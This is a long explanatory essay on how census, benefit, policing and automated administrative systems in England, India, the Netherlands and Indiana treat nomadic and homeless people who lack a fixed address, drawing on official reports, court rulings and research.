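# How automated government systems treat people without a fixed address

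## Why governments ask for an address, and who has no fixed one

A fixed address is a lasting, officially recognised dwelling where the government can find a person, write to them and record them. Most public administration assumes that everybody has exactly one. People without one include herders who move with their animals, Gypsies and Travellers who live on the road, families on boats, and people who sleep in cars, in shelters or on a friend's sofa. Clerks have long found it awkward to deal with them. Software now does much of the clerks' work, from sending reminders to ranking claimants for investigation, and researchers disagree about whether this helps or hurts people without an address.

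Suppose a man lives with his family in a caravan in the south of England, stopping on verges and in car parks. The rules and problems he faces in this example are real.

For the March 2021 census of England and Wales, held during the pandemic, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) sent a letter or paper form to every household on its list of addresses. *Census 2021 General report for England and Wales*, published by ONS, explains that field staff carried paper forms by hand to people with no fixed address. Over the census weekend, a special operation also looked for people on boats, on the road and sleeping rough. ONS limited it to three days because someone who moves may turn up in several places over a six-week operation, and staff might count them more than once. ONS acknowledges low return rates for some of these groups. *Younger and more likely to be looking after relatives* (2023),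 an article from the community news outlet Travellers' Times, says people living roadside were unlikely to have taken part because the forms went mainly to registered sites. This is broadly consistent with ONS's account, since ONS had to locate people in advance and a registered site is much easier to locate than a lay-by.

Later the man claims a benefit and gives a relative's house as a care-of address. In *Economic and financial exclusion experienced by Gypsies and Travellers in England*, written for the charity Friends, Families and Travellers, Kirkby, Dolling and colleagues (2023) report that people in his position still miss letters and therefore the appointments in them. The office may then reduce or withdraw the payment. He also needs a bank account. Under 2015 regulations, banks should offer a basic account to customers with no fixed address, but the charity still helps people whom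 banks have turned away. The charity gives no rate for either problem, and a casework service mostly meets people who already have a problem.

If a police officer stops a man who lives in a caravan and suspects him of a minor offence, suspicion alone does not justify an arrest. Under the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, Section 24* (1984), the officer must also have reasonable grounds for believing the arrest is necessary for one of several listed reasons. One is to establish the suspect's address when the officer cannot readily find it out or has reason to doubt the one given. An older version of the police guidance, *Code G Statutory power of arrest by police officers* (2006), replaced in 2012, accepted an address for a summons if the person would be there long enough to receive one. The man may have no address that meets this test, whereas a settled driver can give a street and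 number.

Having an address can also harm people if police treat them worse because of where they live. In interviews for ONS's *Gypsies' and Travellers' lived experiences, justice, England and Wales* (2022), one man said that police had refused him bail because he lived on a caravan site. He spent about six weeks on remand, and the courts eventually threw the case out. Another described how police could stop a driver two or three times a week after seeing him come out of a site. ONS did not interview police officers for the study, so these accounts give only one side.

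### Five jobs for one line on a form

The man met the same blank box three times, and the office behind it wanted something different each time.

A census office uses addresses as its sampling unit because nobody has a complete list of people to count. Statisticians start from a list of dwellings and ask who lives in each. In 2021 ONS tracked census returns by address and sent officers to addresses where nobody had replied. It also used a sample of postcodes for the second survey that estimated how many people the census had missed.

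Addresses help link records across databases. Two records for a John Smith born in 1980 are more likely to describe the same person if the street also matches, but every move breaks that match. Addresses can also be unreliable for people who live in buildings. The Office for National Statistics found student halls attached to the wrong property reference numbers, and some people who requested a new census code chose a different entry for the same building, which created duplicates.

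Banks and surgeries often treat an address as proof that somebody lives in the area or is who they claim to be. Participants in ONS's *Gypsies’ and Travellers' lived experiences, health, England and Wales* (2022) described difficulty registering with a doctor without one. Benefit offices and courts need a way to send notices, and once an office has posted a letter, it usually acts as if the person has read it.

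Governments also use an address to decide which office is responsible for a person. In England, schools, social care and homelessness help are arranged through local councils, and a council may refer a homeless applicant to another area where the person has a "local connection", which often comes from having lived there. A family that moves every few weeks can find that each council considers another one responsible.

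In practice, an address may serve some of these purposes but not others. A man can receive letters at a care-of address, but a census officer will not find him there, and the address does not show which council should offer him a pitch. Which purposes go unmet depends largely on how a person lives, and the following is a rough guide.

| Group | What they have instead | Where the address tends to fail |
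|---|---|---|
| Mobile pastoralists | Seasonal pastures, sometimes across a border | Counting; deciding which office is responsible |
| Roadside Gypsies and Travellers | A verge or car park, until they have to leave | Notices; deciding which office is responsible |
| Boat dwellers with no permanent mooring | A boat that keeps moving | Proof of residence; record matching |
| India's denotified and nomadic tribes | Camps or settlements, often without papers | Proof of residence |
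| Homeless people | A street, a shelter or a sofa | Counting; notices |
| Vehicle dwellers | A parked car or van | Counting; proof of residence |
| Seasonal workers | A home in one place and a bed in another | Record matching; notices that go to the wrong one |

How homeless people are counted depends on how they are classified. For the 2021 census, the ONS linked each rough sleeper to an establishment such as a day or night shelter, so those who stayed away from shelters had no obvious place in the count. Someone sleeping on a friend's sofa was supposed to be included on the friend's form. When some rough sleepers were moved into hotels during the pandemic, staff were unsure whether to record them as rough sleepers.

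### How many people

Nobody has a good total, and the reason is circular: the normal way to count people begins with their addresses.

Published estimates of the world's pastoralist population range from tens of millions to several hundred million, and much of that spread comes from differing definitions. Cultural Survival's *Introduction*, an old essay from an Indigenous rights organisation, reserves the term "pastoral nomads" for societies that specialise in keeping animals and must move periodically to do so. That excludes Gypsies and migrant farm workers, who travel without herds, and Texas cattlemen, who stay in one place. The essay also points out that many herders farm, trade or drive trucks. Census officials have to decide whether a family still counts as pastoralist when half its members have taken jobs in town.

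India's denotified tribes are communities that colonial law listed as criminal until the country removed them from the list after independence. Together with other nomadic communities, they are usually estimated at somewhat over 100 million people. That estimate comes from a government commission that reported in 2008, and India's 2011 census had no single category to check it against. Many of these communities settled long ago, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many people move today.

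In the United States, local agencies and volunteers count homeless people on one night each January. In 2024 they counted 771,480. The method leaves out people staying with friends, and counters cannot easily tell whether someone is asleep in a parked van. People who live in vehicles appear in official figures mainly through counts like this one, if at all. Seasonal workers appear in labour and visa statistics, which record their jobs better than where they sleep.

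Even in England, which has a large statistical office, there are no good figures for the small number of roadside Travellers. Travellers' Times put them at about 2,000 to 3,000 in the spring of 2021 but gave no method. Councils count caravans rather than people, and in 2025 they reported 340 in January and 584 in July on encampments on land that Travellers did not own. Guessing three or four people to a caravan gives between 1,000 and 2,300 people, which is the same order of magnitude as the Travellers' Times estimate.

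MHCLG's *Traveller caravan count statistics* (2026), the English housing ministry's response to a consultation, ends the July count and keeps the January one. Most respondents worked in local government, and 80% of all respondents wanted a single annual count. The ministry chose winter because it better reflects the need for permanent sites. Respondents also said that unauthorised stopping peaks in summer, when people travel for work, fairs and weddings. The ministry says it will explore other ways to collect data on unauthorised sites, but until it finds one, the official count will take place when unauthorised stopping is near its lowest point of the year.

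### Most Gypsies, Travellers and Roma are settled

The large majority of Gypsies, Roma and Travellers in England and Wales have a fixed address, although writers on this subject often use the phrase as if it meant people without one. ONS counted 71,440 people who identified as Gypsy or Irish Traveller in 2021. Of those who lived in households, 21.6% were in a caravan or another mobile or temporary structure, and the most common home was a semi-detached house. Many caravans stand on permanent sites. Roma are a separate group, mostly more recent arrivals from continental Europe. ONS counted 103,020 of them, and 84.5% lived in rented homes. Understanding Patient Data, a British programme on the use of health records, describes Roma in Britain as generally settled in cities and large towns, and says that only a very small number of Romani people still live by the roadside and travel all year.

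The census missed some people on the road, so its housing figures overrepresent settled people, but not by enough to matter here. Even if it missed all 3,000 people in the higher roadside estimate, adding them back would raise the share in caravans and similar homes from 21.6% to about 25%.

The census probably misses more Romany Gypsies and Travellers at ordinary addresses, who did not answer or did not give their ethnicity, than it misses on the roadside. Travellers' Times' *England and Wales Census 2021 results released* (2022) cites estimates of 200,000 to 300,000 Romany Gypsies and Travellers in England and Wales, based on caravan counts and school rolls, and mentions campaigners' estimates of up to a million. Kirkby and colleagues use 300,000 once for the whole United Kingdom and once, in a footnote, for England and Wales alone, so the figure is an order of magnitude at best. If it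 is roughly right, roadside families make up around one in a hundred of this population.

Participants in ONS's *Gypsies’ and Travellers’ lived experiences, culture and identities, England and Wales* (2022) differed considerably in how much they preferred a nomadic life, and some people live in houses only because they ran out of places to stop. According to Friends, Families and Travellers' *Submission for the seventh periodic report of the United Kingdom* (2025), research in 2024 found that just 9% of local authorities had any authorised places for short stays (transit provision).

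Ethnicity and mobility therefore need to be recorded separately. A Traveller who lives in a house may face ethnic prejudice but get every letter, while someone with no Traveller ancestry who lives in a van may get no letters without facing that prejudice. An analysis that uses "no fixed address" as a proxy for being a Traveller will miss nearly all Travellers and include many other people. Analysts are tempted to use this proxy because datasets often lack the proper field. Hospital Episode Statistics, a main dataset on English hospital care, has 16 ethnic categories but none for Gypsies, Roma or Travellers.

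### What "automated" covers

The software in these offices ranges from very simple to very new, and public argument tends to call all of it AI.

A rule engine follows instructions that people have written, such as sending a reminder if no form has come back from an address by a set date. This is not AI in any useful sense, but it can still go wrong on a large scale because it acts on whatever the record contains. In late March 2021, a fault in logging paper returns led the census system to schedule visits to households that had already replied, and ONS had to pause fieldwork in some areas.

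Record matching, or record linkage, uses software to decide whether two records describe the same person. Some systems require exact agreement on a few fields. Others weigh partial agreement and calculate a probability, and some of those learn the weights from examples. Only the systems that learn the weights are AI, but a claimant who was mistaken for someone else could not tell which kind of system made the error.

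A learned score comes from a model that a developer has fitted to past cases. It may rank people by how likely they seem to be committing fraud, or to need help. This is machine learning, and so a form of AI, even when the model is small and old. Image recognition is also AI. A developer trains a network on labelled pictures until it can recognise a number plate, a tent or a caravan. Some English councils already use drones for the caravan count, but this involves AI only if software analyses the images. Language models, the newest kind of AI, read and write text. An office can use one to answer questions, summarise a file or draft a decision letter.

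Nothing in the invented man's story needed AI. A list of addresses, the post and a police officer's judgement were enough.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any system that decides who gets something can make exclusion errors, which means refusing or removing someone who is entitled, and inclusion errors, which means accepting or keeping someone who is not. Here are made-up figures for a benefit with 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom have no fixed address.

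| Applicants | Entitled | Wrongly refused (exclusion errors) | Not entitled | Wrongly accepted (inclusion errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fixed address | 760 | 60 (8%) | 190 | 19 (10%) |
| Without one | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| All | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |

A manager who sees only the bottom row will learn that the system treats 10% of entitled people badly, but not that the rate is 50% for those without an address. This group is so small that solving the problem for them completely would lower the overall rate only from 10% to 7.5%, which gives the manager a weak incentive to try.

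Reducing one type of error can also increase the other. Suppose the office starts requiring a recent utility bill. This might stop ten of the 20 people it wrongly accepts, which would halve the inclusion errors. It might also stop the 20 entitled people without an address who had been getting through. The exclusion rate for people without an address would then be 100%, while the overall exclusion rate would rise to only 12.5%. People who never applied, perhaps because they had heard about the utility bill, appear in neither the table nor the statistics.

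A percentage also depends on the group it is measured against. The 20 wrongly accepted people are 10% of those not entitled but under 3% of everyone accepted, and an agency can truthfully publish either figure.

### Three views

There are three main views of how automation affects people without a fixed address. The first is that they lose out because official records omit them or describe them badly, so better data and software will include them. The second is that automation excludes them, because software treats everyone as having one address and leaves no clerk to make exceptions. The third is that being recorded is itself a danger, because a state that can identify, count and locate people, which the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, can also use that knowledge to move them on or punish them.

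## The view that better data brings people in

Many campaigners for nomadic communities want governments to record more about those communities, even in India, where a colonial law once officially listed whole groups as criminal.

1. Governments share out money, parliamentary seats and services partly according to how many people they count.
2. A community that officials miss, or file under another name, gets less than its share.
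3. Better categories and better methods can count such a community properly.
4. Governments should therefore record these people more fully.

In Down To Earth's *De-notified, nomadic and semi-nomadic tribes must have their own separate entry* (2026), the Indian linguist and activist Ganesh Devy asks how anyone can run welfare measures for communities when nobody knows how many people belong to them. Lancaster University's *Count us properly*, a blog post about Romani Gypsies, Roma and Travellers in Britain, similarly argues that groups missing from the data are also absent where officials make decisions.

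Census counts affect funding, but less directly than campaigners sometimes suggest. Suppose a government divides £10 million between two districts in proportion to their census populations. Each has 100,000 residents, but in one district the census misses half of the 4,000 herders. That district is counted as having 98,000 people and gets about £50,000 less than it should. If the census had missed 2,000 people in each district, neither would have lost anything, because the total is fixed. The loss also falls on everyone in the district, and if a better census recovered the £50,000, the council could spend all of it on roads in town.

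Counting a community helps it more when a rule ties a benefit to that community by name. India reserves seats in parliament and state assemblies for Scheduled Castes (mostly castes once treated as untouchable) and Scheduled Tribes (mostly indigenous peoples), roughly in proportion to their populations. A looser third category, Other Backward Classes, has quotas in public jobs and education. The state of Telangana wants to link money to data more closely. According to *Census 2027*, an opinion article in Governance Now, it has used a caste survey to build an index of disadvantage and has promised to base its next budget on that index.

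### The campaign for a census column

India's denotified and nomadic tribes are spread across all these categories. Yadav (2026), in *Denotified, Nomadic Tribes have always been ignored. Census can fix that*, reports that a national commission in 2017 found about 1,200 of these communities on the existing lists and another 269 on none of them. The same community can be on different lists in different states. According to Yadav, campaigners want the state to acknowledge these communities, count them in the 2027 census and eventually give them their own schedule in the constitution.

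Apart from the numbers, Devy argues for a separate entry on the grounds that denotified people live with a constant fear of police questioning and arrest. Many of them already have Scheduled Caste or similar status, but Devy says others in those categories may not share this fear. Balak Ram Sansi, an organiser quoted in The Wire's *Denotified Tribes Across Country Demand Constitutional Recognition, Separate Column in 2027 Census*, feared that without their own column and code "we will be lost once again".

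For some months the government's intentions were unclear. In January 2026 the social justice ministry assured community leaders that the census would count denotified people, but Singh (2026), in *The Constitutional Case for a Denotified Tribes Schedule*, finds that the assurance had no legally binding basis. In February The Wire, citing The Hindu, reported that the Registrar General, who runs the census, had agreed to include them in the caste count. At the end of March Yadav wrote that the same office had "sealed its lips". These accounts may be compatible, since a census that asks everyone's caste will include denotified people without giving them a separate column.

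Campaigners also petitioned the Supreme Court, which turned them down on 24 March. ThePrint's *SC refuses to entertain PIL seeking inclusion of denotified tribes in Census* (2026) records that their lawyer asked for statistical visibility, not Scheduled Tribe status. The judges held that census categories were a matter of policy and sent the petitioners back to the Registrar General. The Chief Justice also called the petition a move to divide society and suggested that it came from outside India, but ThePrint's report contains no evidence for that suggestion. A more reasonable worry behind the hostility is that a count would lead to demands for new quotas. Yadav's list of demands shows that many campaigners do hope for new quotas.

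The same court has accepted that counting matters for welfare. NDTV reported that when the court dismissed a petition against asking about caste at all, it said the government "must know" how many people belong to backward castes.

On 14 August the government published the 40 questions for the main phase of the census, and Down To Earth's *Census 2027 to include question related to caste* (2026) lists them all. Question 10 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/ Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". There is no column for denotified or nomadic tribes. Other questions cover family, religion, language, schooling, work, migration, and mobile, voter, passport and Aadhaar (national identity) numbers. Question 30 asks for a permanent residential address, and the published list includes no guidance on what an enumerator should write for a family without one.

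The campaign has therefore almost certainly lost its column for this census. Ranjan (2026) reported in *Census 2027* that door-to-door counting would start in four states on 1 December 2026 and in most of the country on 25 January 2027.

A usable count might still be possible. Earlier Indian censuses published totals for each Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe by name, so analysts could add up the totals for those that are also denotified. For everyone else, the enumerator writes down whatever caste the person gives, according to *The OBC conundrum in India’s Census 2027* (Sharma, 2026). Staff could later match these answers to the 2017 commission's list.

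That would be a large job. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician of India, told Ranjan for a separate explainer that the country has over four million castes and sub-castes. He said officials could not sort the answers to a similar open question in 2011 into meaningful numbers. Another group, representing Other Backward Classes, asked the Supreme Court to order a drop-down list of their castes. *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the court refused in October.

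A column would not have solved everything either, because enumerators cannot classify families in camps they never visit. Enumerators may also ignore what people tell them. *In the name of the people*, published by the People's Archive of Rural India, quotes a man from a misclassified community who complains that census workers put them under "whatever category they please".

### Three boxes instead of two

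The British campaign is also about categories. The 2021 census of England and Wales had one box for "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" and a new one for "Roma". In its briefing *The Importance of accurate ethnic monitoring and data inclusion* (2025), the British charity Traveller Movement asks for three separate categories for Romani (Gypsy), Roma and Irish Traveller.

The charity's best evidence is that government departments combine the groups differently. The Ministry of Justice puts Gypsies with Irish Travellers, while the Department for Education puts Gypsies with Roma. A researcher could not use these figures to find out whether English Gypsy boys who leave school early are more likely to end up in prison, because the school data mixes them with Roma and the prison data mixes them with Irish Travellers.

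The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to removing disadvantages that ethnic minorities suffer, and the charity argues that they cannot do this for groups they do not record. The argument is reasonable, although the duty is weaker than an Indian quota. A council that has counted its Irish Travellers must consider their needs, but being counted does not entitle any of them to a pitch.

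In March 2026 Baroness Whitaker, a member of the House of Lords, asked the government what it was doing about the problem. Parallel Parliament's *Travellers* (2026) records the reply from Darren Tierney, the head of ONS. He said that statisticians were reviewing the standard ethnicity question for public bodies, had consulted on extra boxes and would publish a new version by the end of 2026. The review would keep the existing groups, but Tierney did not promise to separate Gypsies from Irish Travellers. Public bodies could still ignore the new standard, so the two departments could keep using different groupings.

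Officials would still learn little about who has a fixed address from separate boxes for Romani Gypsies and Irish Travellers, since Traveller Movement estimates that only 2% of people in these groups live permanently on the road.

### What AI is supposed to add

Both campaigns mostly need new boxes on forms, and adding those does not require AI. The argument for AI is that it could reach people whom forms miss and make it cheap to treat them individually.

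Some people hope that software can find settlements that no register lists. In 2021 Google researchers released Open Buildings, a set of building outlines that a neural network had drawn from satellite images of Africa. They suggested using it to estimate populations and to give addresses to buildings without one, so that residents could get services more easily. The data could help a family in an unregistered but permanent settlement, but it would help much less if the family lived in a tent that had moved since the image was taken.

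Another claim is that governments can enrol people who have not applied. Estonia's Social Insurance Board does this for family benefits by offering parents the money when a birth enters the population register. This works with ordinary rules and a good register, but it does not reach people who are missing from the register.

Togo tried something closer to AI during the pandemic. It had no complete register of poor households, so researchers including Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock used satellite images to find poor areas and mobile phone records to estimate which subscribers were poorest. They reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9 to 35% more than methods based on a full social register would have. People still had to register by phone, and the scheme used voter registration to decide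 where they lived.

AI can also read documents that do not fit a form. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used software to read incoming letters and pick out those from people who might be vulnerable. The department argued that staff could then help these people sooner. This use is real but modest, because the software only sorts the post. Software that accepted a site manager's letter as proof of residence would be far more useful to someone without a utility bill, but it would also require a change in the rules on proof.

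The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in government, argued in 2024 that automating routine benefits work would give staff more time for people with complex needs. That depends on managers, who could cut jobs instead. Automated advice has been tried more in practice. Jugalbandi, a chatbot that Microsoft and the Indian research group AI4Bharat launched in 2023, answers questions about government schemes in several Indian languages over WhatsApp. A herder can use it to find out which certificate to ask for, but still depends on the district office to issue it.

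### Whether people will tick the box

A new category works only if people are willing to use it. Traveller Movement's own research found that 76% of Romani, Roma and Traveller people had hidden their ethnicity to avoid discrimination. This seems to have lowered the census count. "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" has been on the form since 2011, but the number who chose it in 2021 was only about a quarter to a third of outside estimates. Unless those estimates are far too high, the census is missing many of the people the category was meant to count.

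People who hide their ethnicity may also differ from those who declare it. Traveller Movement mentions successful business owners who conceal theirs. If many of them also hide it in official surveys, the figures will make the community look poorer than it is, and splitting the box in three will not correct this error.

India's 2027 census will drop its category for beggars and vagrants and count them under "others". Nair reports in *Census 2027 Drops ‘Beggars, Vagrants’ Category From Non-Economic Activity List* that the number of non-workers recorded in this category fell from about 630,000 in 2001 to 380,000 in 2011. Officials reportedly considered the figures unreliable because people were ashamed to describe themselves that way. Some of the fall may have been real, and many activists choose the label "denotified" for themselves. But when people avoid a stigmatised category, officials can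 use the low count as a reason to remove it.

The other questions on the Indian form may make trust harder to win. Ranjan reports that some analysts think they resemble questions planned in 2019 for a population register, which opposition parties feared would lead to a register of citizens. A family with few papers has good reason to be nervous about a form that asks for nationality, parents' details and identity numbers. The government's Press Information Bureau says the Census Act keeps personal answers confidential and bars their use as evidence in court.

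Campaigners acknowledge the problem. *Count us properly* argues that low reporting often reflects mistrust rather than small numbers, and that governments should let communities help write the questions and act against prejudice while collecting the data. This seems right, but it makes the proposal slower and more expensive than adding a box to a form. Mistrust also means early figures will be too low, and a ministry could use them to justify spending less.

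### Whether anything comes with it

In India, welfare money has gone unspent while people lacked the paperwork to claim it. A national scheme for denotified tribes, known as SEED, was meant to spend 2 billion rupees over five years on education, health, housing and livelihoods. Singh, a law student, found that it had spent only a fraction of this. Applicants need a certificate showing that they belong to a denotified tribe, and only some districts in about half a dozen states issue one. Officials often refuse it to people who already hold a certificate for another category.

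In this case the government set aside the money without a census count, and a certificate requirement kept people from getting it. A census column would not have helped them directly, because census answers are confidential and so can't be used as proof of membership.

Gujarat shows that a state can budget for these communities without waiting for the census. Prokerala's *DNT Liberation Day* (2026) reports that the state has allocated 1.7 billion rupees for their welfare in 2026–27, nearly as much in one year as SEED was meant to spend nationally in five. Actual spending may fall short of the allocation, as it did under SEED, but the budget and the recognised category came before the census data.

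Singh replies that a census would give denotified communities the evidence to win a share of jobs and college places and defend it in court, even though it would not give anyone money directly. Indian courts allow governments to reserve part of an existing quota for the worst-off communities within it, but only if adequate data show that those communities are worse off.

The count would also make it harder to present a small scheme as generous. By the 2008 commission's estimate of 107 million people, SEED's entire five-year budget comes to about 19 rupees each, or roughly 20 US cents. A minister can dismiss that calculation today because it relies on an old population estimate, but would find it harder to dismiss one based on the government's own census.

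## The view that automation shuts people out

A government could count every nomadic family correctly and still fail to pay them benefits because its software was designed for people who live in houses. Critics of automation expect this to happen often, even without hostile officials or software bugs.

An online claim form might not let claimants go on to the next page until they enter a street and a postcode. The designer would have a sensible reason for making the box compulsory, since nearly all claimants have an address and some forget to type it. On a paper form, a clerk could have written "caravan, lay-by past the garage" and dealt with the claim anyway. A clerk who now answers the phone would see the same screen as the claimant and couldn't get past the box either. Nobody would have decided to exclude people who live in caravans, but the claim would stay unfinished and the office would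 count the claimant as one more person who started a form and gave up.

Adding an option for "no fixed address" would fix that page. But other parts of the system may use the address too, perhaps to post a decision, choose a local office or look for two claims from one household. Each part needs an instruction for claimants without an address. If the designers forget one, the claim gets stuck there instead, and tests on typical claims will not reveal the mistake. Designers have to anticipate odd cases that a clerk could deal with as they came up.

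### From the clerk to the designer

Officials in the Netherlands lost, in stages, the freedom to make exceptions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change at the office that awarded student grants. Its officials were at first what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal with citizens in person and have real discretion over what those citizens receive. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. If a student's parent was a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, the officials estimated the family's income.

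The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. But to automate one step, it had to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and after a new law in 1986 they mostly typed in forms. A person assessed a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, students began entering their own details and the computer fetched data from other agencies, so the office also needed fewer typists. Designers, managers and a help desk remained, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy.

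System designers gained much of the discretion that officials once had, because someone still had to turn vague legal terms into code. In the student grant system, designers interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who defines a "resident" as someone listed in the population register makes a similar choice, which affects every unregistered person who applies.

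The law was sometimes an obstacle as well as the software. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis found that the automated system could not do this, and the law introduced with the system did not allow it either.

Missing information also doesn't have to lead to a refusal. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, including some with an international element where the database held too little information. They could also decide cases involving families with no address, provided the system's designers had thought of such families.

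Mistakes can be harder to undo than to prevent. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete its code and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. Other agencies might already have used the code. In *The Digital Cage*, Widlak gives the example of Esther, a model citizen who works abroad too often and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote, because agencies share registry data. A family that often moves within the country could have the same problem if its rights depended on staying registered in one place.

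### The cost of claiming

Someone can also lose a benefit because claiming it is too much trouble, even if no system refuses the claim. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided that trouble into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. They can be large. In one survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43% of Americans entitled to a tax credit for low earners had not heard of it. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first. A reminder is about the cheapest improvement an agency can make, and software makes it cheaper still. But a posted reminder does nothing for someone with no postal address, and it may widen the gap between that person and everyone else.

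Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms and finding documents, and the time and money spent on the process. A woman who uses her sister's address has to travel there to collect her letters, and if she collects one late she may have to start the process again. *Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities and the right to social security*, by the charity Friends, Families and Travellers, cites Citizens Advice research on people who had lived in a Gypsy or Traveller community and had trouble getting post over a ten-year period. Because of this trouble, 79% had missed health appointments and 71% had lost money. The research covered only people who already had a postal problem, so these figures show how serious the problem is but not how common it is.

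Moving services online removes some burdens and adds others. Dutch parents usually only have to check a child benefit application that the computer has already filled in. The UCSF Benioff Homelessness and Housing Initiative, a research group in California, points out that homeless people may lack a stable address, steady internet access and reliable transport. Someone who lacks all three and misses a letter cannot easily go online or visit an office instead.

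Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. A claimant with no address has to explain to each new official why the address field is blank, which may mean saying that she sleeps in her car, and some people would rather not claim than do this.

Moynihan and colleagues accept that burdens often serve legitimate purposes. Proof of residence, for example, can prevent the same person from claiming in two places. They also argue that politicians choose how heavy the burdens are. A politician who wants a smaller programme can ask for more documents instead of voting to cut it, and few voters will notice. Herd and Moynihan's *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (2023) adds that people easily miss how far governments target burdens at marginalised groups. The theory does not condemn software as such, since a government could also use it to lighten all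 three costs.

### Indiana's call centres

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, has done most to bring these worries into public debate. Her book *Automating Inequality* covers three systems, including one that scores homeless people in Los Angeles for housing. In *High-Tech Homelessness*, an extract published in American Scientist in 2018, she argues that governments try out intrusive technology in "low rights environments", where people have little power to object, and that they treat poverty as a shortage of information. The lawyer Gary Blasi tells her that homelessness is "a carpentry problem", because a better database does not add any housing. She suggests that engineers ask whether a tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it targeted people who were not poor.

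Her main example of automated benefits is Indiana. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM to modernise how it decided who could get food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Eubanks's article *Want to Cut Welfare?* in The Nation, people would apply online, fax their documents to a processing centre and speak to private call-centre staff. Previously, each family had a caseworker. Under the new system a computer queued tasks for whichever worker was free, so nobody saw the whole case. A retired caseworker called it "piecework". Staff still conducted interviews, which makes Indiana closer to a screen-level bureaucracy than to a fully automated one.

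The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties, according to Midpage (2016), a legal research service. So many faxes soon disappeared that advocates called the processing centre in Marion a black hole. The ACLU (2012), a civil liberties organisation that sued the state, said applicants had to send as many as 20 or 30 documents, including utility bills, and that the agency rejected applicants if one was missing. It then posted them a letter, sometimes to the wrong address, saying they had "failed to cooperate".

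There is no good figure for how many of these applicants had no fixed address, but those who didn't have one would have had no utility bill to fax. The refusal might have gone to a place they had left, and missing a call back on a prepaid phone could also have counted as failing to cooperate.

Eubanks reports that more than a million Indiana residents had lost benefits or failed to get them by 2009, with 54% more denials than in the previous three years. The state had only about 6.4 million people, so the million figure probably includes many repeat applications. A recession had also begun, which brought more claims and therefore more refusals.

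*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, a later study by the economists Wu and Meyer (2023), accounts for the recession much better. It compares counties that got the system with counties that did not, using records on nearly three million recipients. After a year, the system had reduced enrolment by 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. Four years after the state scrapped it, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower.

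Wu and Meyer also found that, among new applicants, the system mostly deterred less needy people, as defenders of paperwork hope it will. Among people already receiving benefits, those who dropped out when they had to prove their eligibility again were needier, with lower incomes, less schooling and more disability. This fits the critics' argument well, but the study tested several changes at once. Indiana's new system combined remote applications, a private contractor, little tolerance for errors and overloaded phone lines. The same software with enough people to answer the phones might have done much less damage. A similar dispute has followed recent Medicaid terminations.

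Eubanks suspects that Indiana automated its welfare system partly to reduce the number of people receiving benefits. The state's caseload had fallen by only 6% in the ten years after the welfare reform of 1996, compared with 58% nationally, and Governor Mitch Daniels called the old system wasteful and often fraudulent. But Daniels himself cancelled the contract in October 2009 and called the plan a "flawed concept". The cancellation also counts against Eubanks's claim that such systems are almost impossible to reverse once they have spread, though it came too late for some people. In an interview published by the radio station WCLK (2018), Eubanks describes the case of Omega Young, who died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal against losing her benefits.

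### What the courts decided

The state and IBM sued each other. IBM had blamed the recession and floods for much of the trouble. In 2012 the trial judge wrote that neither side deserved to win and awarded IBM $52 million. Indiana's Supreme Court then held that IBM had seriously breached the contract, and *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019) upheld a judgment that left IBM owing about $78 million.

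Because this was a contract dispute, it did not settle whether remote applications could have worked, but it gives some idea of what restoring in-person help costs. Indiana replaced the system with a hybrid that returned decisions to local offices and gave claimants more contact with staff in person. The damages included $125 million for the state's extra costs in making that change. One judge dissented because the hybrid was more expensive than the system Indiana had ordered.

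Sheila Perdue had a hearing impairment that the agency knew about, but The Indiana Lawyer's *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief* reports that the agency automatically scheduled her for a telephone interview and then refused her benefits for failing to cooperate. In *Perdue v. Gargano*, a case brought by claimants, Dickson (2012), writing for Indiana's Supreme Court, ruled that the refusal notices were unconstitutional. The notices gave standard reasons such as "Failure to verify Indiana residency" without saying which document was missing or what was wrong with it.

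The victory was limited. The court let the agency keep refusing food stamps to people who failed to cooperate, and it held that Perdue was entitled to reasonable help but not necessarily to a caseworker. After the ruling, applicants could expect clearer letters, but those without an address might not receive them.

### Clerks can be worse

Defenders of automation reply that critics idealize the old clerks. The Dutch officials who rang students for a chat also gave girls smaller grants on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Eubanks herself writes that white American caseworkers used vague rules about "suitable" homes to keep Black families off welfare until the 1960s. Clerks also ask for addresses, and they can use their discretion to invent obstacles for Travellers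 as well as to make exceptions for them.

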